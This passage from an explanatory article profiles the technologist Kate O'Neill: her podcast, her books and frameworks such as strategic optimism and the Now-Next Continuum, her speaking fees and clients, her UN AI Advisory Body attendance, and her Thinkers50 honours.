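She launched The Tech Humanist Show the same year, as a video programme and podcast about how data and technology shape people's lives. Her guests in the introductory episode, *What is a Tech Humanist?*, included Rumman Chowdhury, who works on the ethics of AI, and Chris Gilliard, a prominent critic of surveillance technology. The show let O'Neill reach an audience without relying on a viral tweet and bring in people who had studied the harms more closely than she had. KO Insights describes the programme as "award-winning" on its *Press* page but does not name the award.

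### *A Future So Bright* and strategic optimism

In her next book, *A Future So Bright* (2021), O'Neill considered how people should face a future full of data and new technology while remembering that they help shape it. The publisher was probably KO Insights again, since she moved to Wiley only with the book after this one. The book covers much more than business. It discusses climate change at length, and one section goes through the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals, which include ending poverty and hunger, to show how AI might help with each.

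O'Neill objects to imagining the future as either a utopia or a dystopia. She said in her keynote that hardly anyone believes in the utopia, so only the dystopia remains, and people come to see themselves as its victims. Her alternative is strategic optimism, which means looking for the best possible outcome, admitting the risks, and planning how to reach that outcome.

Part of the planning is to ask what would happen if a project went extremely well. O'Neill told Pondering AI that most organisations list what could go wrong, but few prepare for success. If Whole Foods suddenly wants a small food company's product in hundreds of shops, for example, the company will need more suppliers at once. Success also magnifies careless decisions. Clubhouse, an audio app that grew very fast in early 2021, let users send invitations only if they shared their entire phone address book. This might have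 passed unnoticed in a small trial, but with a large membership it put many people's contact details at risk, including those of people who had never joined.

O'Neill accepts that optimism can deserve its reputation for naivety, but she asks for a plan and an honest list of harms as well as hope. One harm she cites is that facial recognition has led to wrongful accusations in criminal cases, with Black and brown communities suffering most. She wants people from those communities among the leaders who decide how to use the technology. Her attention to harms answers the charge that she ignores bad news, but some danger of naivety remains, because a careful plan can still rest on a hopeful guess about its chances of success. Strategic optimists also need to decide in advance what would make them stop.

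The podcast's host, Kimberly Nevala, raised another objection, that calling technology both good and bad is trying to have it both ways. O'Neill distinguished "both and" from what she calls "both-side-ism", the assumption that if one statement is acceptable, its opposite must be too. Someone who says the world is round doesn't have to accept that it is flat. But because both are true, a person can believe that AI can make wind farms more efficient and that it can spread bias.

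The logic is sound, but cases where a company has to choose are harder. For example, a police force might want to buy a system that will catch some criminals and wrongly accuse some innocent people. Thinking in terms of "both and" ensures that the company considers both facts, but it still has to decide whether to sell.

### How many books?

By 2021 O'Neill had written five books, but sources count them differently. In January 2019 The Journal credited her with two, counting only those on technology. Around the same time, Joel counted four in *The Tech Humanist With Kate O'Neill*, a total that must include the memoir and *Lessons from Los Gatos*, her short book about Netflix. In 2021 Nevala counted three, again only the technology books, which now included the newly published *A Future So Bright*.

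KO Insights' page of her books includes the Netflix book but omits the memoir, while ThriftBooks lists the memoir and omits the Netflix book. Counting *What Matters Next*, published in 2025, her books total six, the number given in her Audible author biography.

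## Her advisory, speaking and writing work today

Most of what KO Insights now sells is tied to *What Matters Next*, O'Neill's sixth book. She gives keynotes on it, records short talks about it and offers a private call to anyone who buys 50 copies. The firm seems to have grown since 2015, when she ran it alone. In late 2024 she told Inspired Purpose Partners that she had an "extended team of people", without saying how many.

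### Keynotes, workshops and advice

Speaking is the most visible part of the business. KO Insights offers in-person and online keynotes on technology decisions, strategic optimism, the effects of data and AI on people, and the metaverse (shared virtual worlds). O'Neill also runs workshops and retreats for executives and non-profit boards.

Leading Authorities, a speakers' bureau, quotes $20,000 to $35,000 for one of her speeches, whether in New York, where she lives, or elsewhere in the United States. The range is a guideline, and customers have to ask for an exact fee. ThinkersOne, which sells brief video sessions with business authors, charges $995 for either a 15-minute talk recorded for one customer or a 15-minute live question session. Buyers may show the recording to their own staff but may not use it in advertising. KO Insights prices 50 copies of her book *What Matters Next* at $1,377,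 or about $27.50 each, and the purchase comes with a 30-minute call.

KO Insights advises clients on new technology, AI ethics and digital transformation. Clients work out a plan with O'Neill, start carrying it out, and meet her again when they run into questions or obstacles, monthly if they wish. KO Insights does not publish a price for this work.

### Clients and audiences

KO Insights' fullest list of her "clients and audiences" has 16 organisations. They are six technology or online companies (Google, Microsoft, IBM, Adobe, Zoom and Etsy), four other companies (Getty Images, McDonald's, Colgate-Palmolive and Coca-Cola), three universities (Yale, Harvard and Cambridge), the cities of Austin and Amsterdam, and the United Nations. ThinkersOne describes Google, Adobe, IBM, Yale, Amsterdam and the United Nations simply as her clients. KO Insights' wording is safer, because a company whose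 staff once heard her speak may never have taken her advice about AI.

Most of the details O'Neill and her firm give are about events. She led a session at a Google department's retreat in Lake Tahoe, according to KO Insights, and she told the SuperCreativity Podcast about a guest lecture at Harvard, in a friend's class for executives. Her profile on eSpeakers, a booking site, lists a keynote at Walmart's headquarters and an annual staff meeting at General Mills. On the podcast she also recalled an engagement in Amsterdam that sounds more like advisory work. She connected it with smart cities and AI ethics, but she did not say who hired her or what they did afterwards.

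Her best-documented work connected with the United Nations is a panel at the COP25 climate conference in Madrid. KO Insights' *Global Climate Change conference* shows that she led it after an approach from a UN-affiliated company. The panellists, who came from Microsoft, small agricultural start-ups and consultancies, discussed how AI might help fight climate change.

KO Insights attributes its praise to an unnamed "Former Client" or "Event Organizer". The most informative tribute is for O'Neill's work between leaders who shared a goal but disagreed on how to reach it. Many companies don't let consultants discuss their work, so the anonymity is not suspicious. It does mean that the list of organisations is fair evidence of where she has worked or spoken, but weak evidence that she changed their decisions.

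### *What Matters Next*

Wiley published *What Matters Next*, a book for leaders who must choose technology before they can know how it will turn out, on 28 January 2025. In *An Excerpt from What Matters Next*, O'Neill recalls an operations executive who approached her after a keynote, in a hall full of stands advertising AI, blockchain and quantum computing. The woman gestured at the stands and asked what any of it meant for her team and the people they served.

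O'Neill thinks such decisions have become harder because technology changes quickly and each choice reaches more people. As evidence of the speed, she cites Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, and a 12-order-of-magnitude increase in computing power between 1965 and 2015. These figures measure different things. Doubling every two years for 50 years multiplies the number of transistors by about 33 million, while 12 orders of magnitude is a trillion-fold increase. Her point holds even with the smaller figure, since few managers have experience of planning for either.

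She also describes a three-way conflict between the future, technology and people. The option that takes a company furthest ahead may depend on the wrong product, or set a precedent that weakens privacy. Human bias makes the choice harder, because people tend to play safe even when the evidence favours taking a risk.

In *What Matters Next Book Guide* (2025), O'Neill describes the "harms of action" that come from adopting technology too quickly and the "harms of inaction" that come from waiting too long, especially when a company already knows that something is hurting people. She calls the course between them "ethical acceleration", which means keeping pace with technology without abandoning human values.

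On the podcast she applied this to a worry she hears from executives, that a new customer service system will be obsolete within three to six months. She usually tells them to go ahead, because a company that has started changing can switch tools more easily than one that has stood still. This is sensible if the company can get out of the contract and take its data with it, but a firm that moves early and signs for five years may become less agile.

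### Transformation and innovation

O'Neill distinguishes digital transformation from innovation, terms that executives often use interchangeably. She uses transformation to mean catching up with what customers expect and competitors already do, and innovation to mean preparing for needs that the market has not yet recognised. As an example of transformation, she cites the many restaurants and shops that hurried during the pandemic to add the mobile ordering that Starbucks and Dunkin' Donuts already had.

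She noticed the confusion in private question sessions after her keynotes. She told the podcast that most chief executives had risen through fields other than technology, and that they were treating catching up to current standards as if it would also prepare them for the future. She advises companies to catch up first, then use the resulting stable systems to try something new.

The distinction is useful for budgeting. A company that is catching up can estimate the cost by studying others that have done the same thing, but one that is trying to get ahead has no such examples. It also can't be sure that it is ahead, because it is hard to tell an idea that customers don't want yet from one they will never want.

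### How the Now-Next Continuum works

The Now-Next Continuum is O'Neill's framework for linking today's decisions to the future they lead to. *The "What Matters Next" Tools Intro Series* starts with the past. Before a large investment, leaders review their last three similar decisions and ask which gave them something to build on and which left them with systems that were costly to maintain. They then use the answers to form "bankable foresights", her term for judgements about what will probably matter later but needs no action yet. Finally, they describe the future they can expect if current trends continue and the one they would prefer. The gap between the two shows where to put money and effort.

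For a particular decision, she turns this into five questions. One of her examples is a company that is moving from spreadsheet reports to an AI analytics system. She invented the case, and it needs a few added details to answer every question:

1. What is the company starting from? Its reports are slow, but its analysts know which figures tend to mislead, and O'Neill would count that knowledge as an asset.
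2. What future does it want? The answer should be a result for people, such as managers getting reliable figures on the same day, rather than "a new AI system".
3. What will happen if it changes nothing? Reports will arrive later as the data grows, which is the cost of waiting.
4. What can connect the present to that future? The company runs both systems during the move, finds out which manual steps add something the software lacks, and keeps those.
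5. How will it know that it is on track? It might count how often analysts have to correct the new system's reports each month.

The bankable foresight O'Neill draws from this case is that the analysts' skill in interpreting data may become more valuable with AI, so the company can redesign their jobs gradually instead of rushing to replace them. This is a hopeful guess, because the company may need fewer analysts if the corrections fall almost to zero. The company will learn this by answering the five questions, but the answers won't settle what it owes the analysts.

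O'Neill warns that some leaders will use the continuum as an excuse to keep analysing, and advises them to set deadlines. Showing that the continuum leads to better decisions is harder. When the podcast's host raised testing, she replied that some tests are qualitative, such as whether a leader sits up and suddenly sees a problem clearly. At Harvard, she said, executives offered examples from their own companies at every step of her method for turning questions into insights. This is good evidence that they found the method easy to apply. Learning whether it improved their choices would require following those choices for years and comparing them with those of similar leaders who didn't use it.

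### What she says about AI

In the guide to the book, O'Neill keeps to the argument of *Tech Humanist*, that leaders should find the overlap between business goals and human needs and use technology to amplify it. She told the podcast that her job in every organisation had been to make sure the business succeeded while "providing for human success as well".

She applied the same reasoning to jobs when she spoke to Inspired Purpose Partners. She accepted that automation had put people out of work and that some roles would inevitably disappear, but she blamed the losses more on managers who lacked vision than on the technology. She said KO Insights never introduced an AI tool to get rid of someone, and that the team looked for other places where that person could add value. A small firm whose owner holds this view can act on it more easily than a listed company under pressure to cut costs.

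O'Neill often uses AI herself. While writing *What Matters Next*, she asked a chatbot to read passages as Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose philosophy she opposes, and object to them. She then either strengthened the argument or decided that the objection did not matter. She also uses AI to look for themes in her reading notes, and it found that she kept saving material about entropy. She makes the final judgement herself in both cases, as she recommends in her TEDx talk, "We Cannot Leave Meaning Up To Machines".

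Her recent posts deal more with public disputes. When McDonald's Netherlands withdrew an AI-generated Christmas advertisement amid a backlash, she wrote that consumers were rejecting such content and would value authenticity more, according to KO Insights' *Blog*. She wrote about the case even though her own publicity lists McDonald's among her clients and audiences. In 2026 she also wrote about a viral video that people could not agree was real, and argued that leaders now have to help their organisations maintain a shared reality.

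She increasingly writes about limits on AI. During the UN General Assembly in September 2025, the journalist Maria Ressa called for international "red lines" on AI, and O'Neill urged immediate action in a post that appears under KO Insights' *responsible ai*. In 2026 she extended the idea to individual organisations after a dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, whose contract was reportedly worth around $200 million. KO Insights' *The Anthropic Test* presents the dispute as a "live-fire exercise in AI governance" and urges every organisation to define its "non-negotiables" now. This is a useful addition to strategic optimism and the continuum, which are better for helping leaders move forward than for helping them decide when to refuse.

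O'Neill also covers subjects other than AI. By June 2026 The Tech Humanist Show had reached its eighth season, on the theme of vision, and her newest post introduced an episode about tariffs with the trade specialist Dmitry Grozoubinski.

### The United Nations AI Advisory Body

O'Neill's role in international AI governance is modest. KO Insights calls her "an invited attendee to United Nations AI Advisory Body meetings", and she does not claim to have been a member.

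The UN formed its AI Advisory Body in October 2023 to recommend how countries should govern AI together. According to its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, the body had 39 members, who served in a personal capacity. In August 2024, one member told reporters that the members had met in person three times, in New York, Geneva and Singapore, and had listened to outside groups at numerous AI events (UN Geneva, *Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology*, 2024).

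KO Insights gives no date or place for the meetings O'Neill attended. As an outsider, she probably attended consultations rather than the members' working sessions, and New York is the most likely place because she lives there. She was at the UN in September 2024 for the Action Days before its Summit of the Future, but *Shaping the Digital Future* (O'Neill, 2024), her account of those days, describes discussions of digital inclusion, sustainability and peace and does not mention the Advisory Body.

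"Invited attendee" is the description to use, as other biographies describe her role more loosely. Her biography on the bookselling site AbeBooks says she "participated in" the body's conversations, which may be true but suggests that she spoke. Her eSpeakers profile lists the body among the rooms "where global policy is actually made".

### Thinkers50

Most of O'Neill's recent honours come from Thinkers50, the organisation that put her on its Radar list in 2020. Thinkers50 (2023) included her on its eight-entry shortlist for the Digital Thinking Award, for *A Future So Bright*. The other entries included a book on the economics of AI by University of Toronto professors Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb. According to Thinkers50's *Distinguished achievement awards*, she was again one of eight on the shortlist in 2025, when Hamilton Mann won for his idea of "artificial integrity".

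*What Matters Next* also made the Thinkers50 list of the ten best new management books of 2025. The bookseller Porchlight longlisted it in the leadership and management category of its awards, and it was a finalist in the International Book Awards.

On 4 November 2025 O'Neill entered the Thinkers50 ranking itself, which the organisation announced at a gala in London's Guildhall. The ranking has 50 entries, some of them pairs of co-authors, but Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *The Most Influential Business School Professors Of 2025* (2025) notes that Thinkers50 now numbers only the top ten. The other 40, including O'Neill, are listed alphabetically without individual ranks. The list also includes the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the psychologist Angela Duckworth.

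Anyone may nominate a thinker, and a panel of advisers considers the names. Thinkers50's *Ranking* sets out ten criteria. Four are the relevance, rigour, reach and resilience of the thinker's ideas. The other six concern visibility and include media coverage, popularity as a speaker, communication skills and practical tools. Thinkers50 does not publish the weights, so it is unclear how much visibility counts, but a busy keynote speaker with a named framework is well placed on several criteria.

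Stuart Crainer and Des Dearlove, who founded Thinkers50 and lead its ranking process, also endorsed *What Matters Next*, calling O'Neill "one of the best in the business" at bridging divides. Endorsements are routine in business publishing, and the advisers also have a say in the ranking. Still, the shortlists, the booklist and the ranking all come from one organisation whose founders already admired her work, so they count for less than the same honours from separate judges would.
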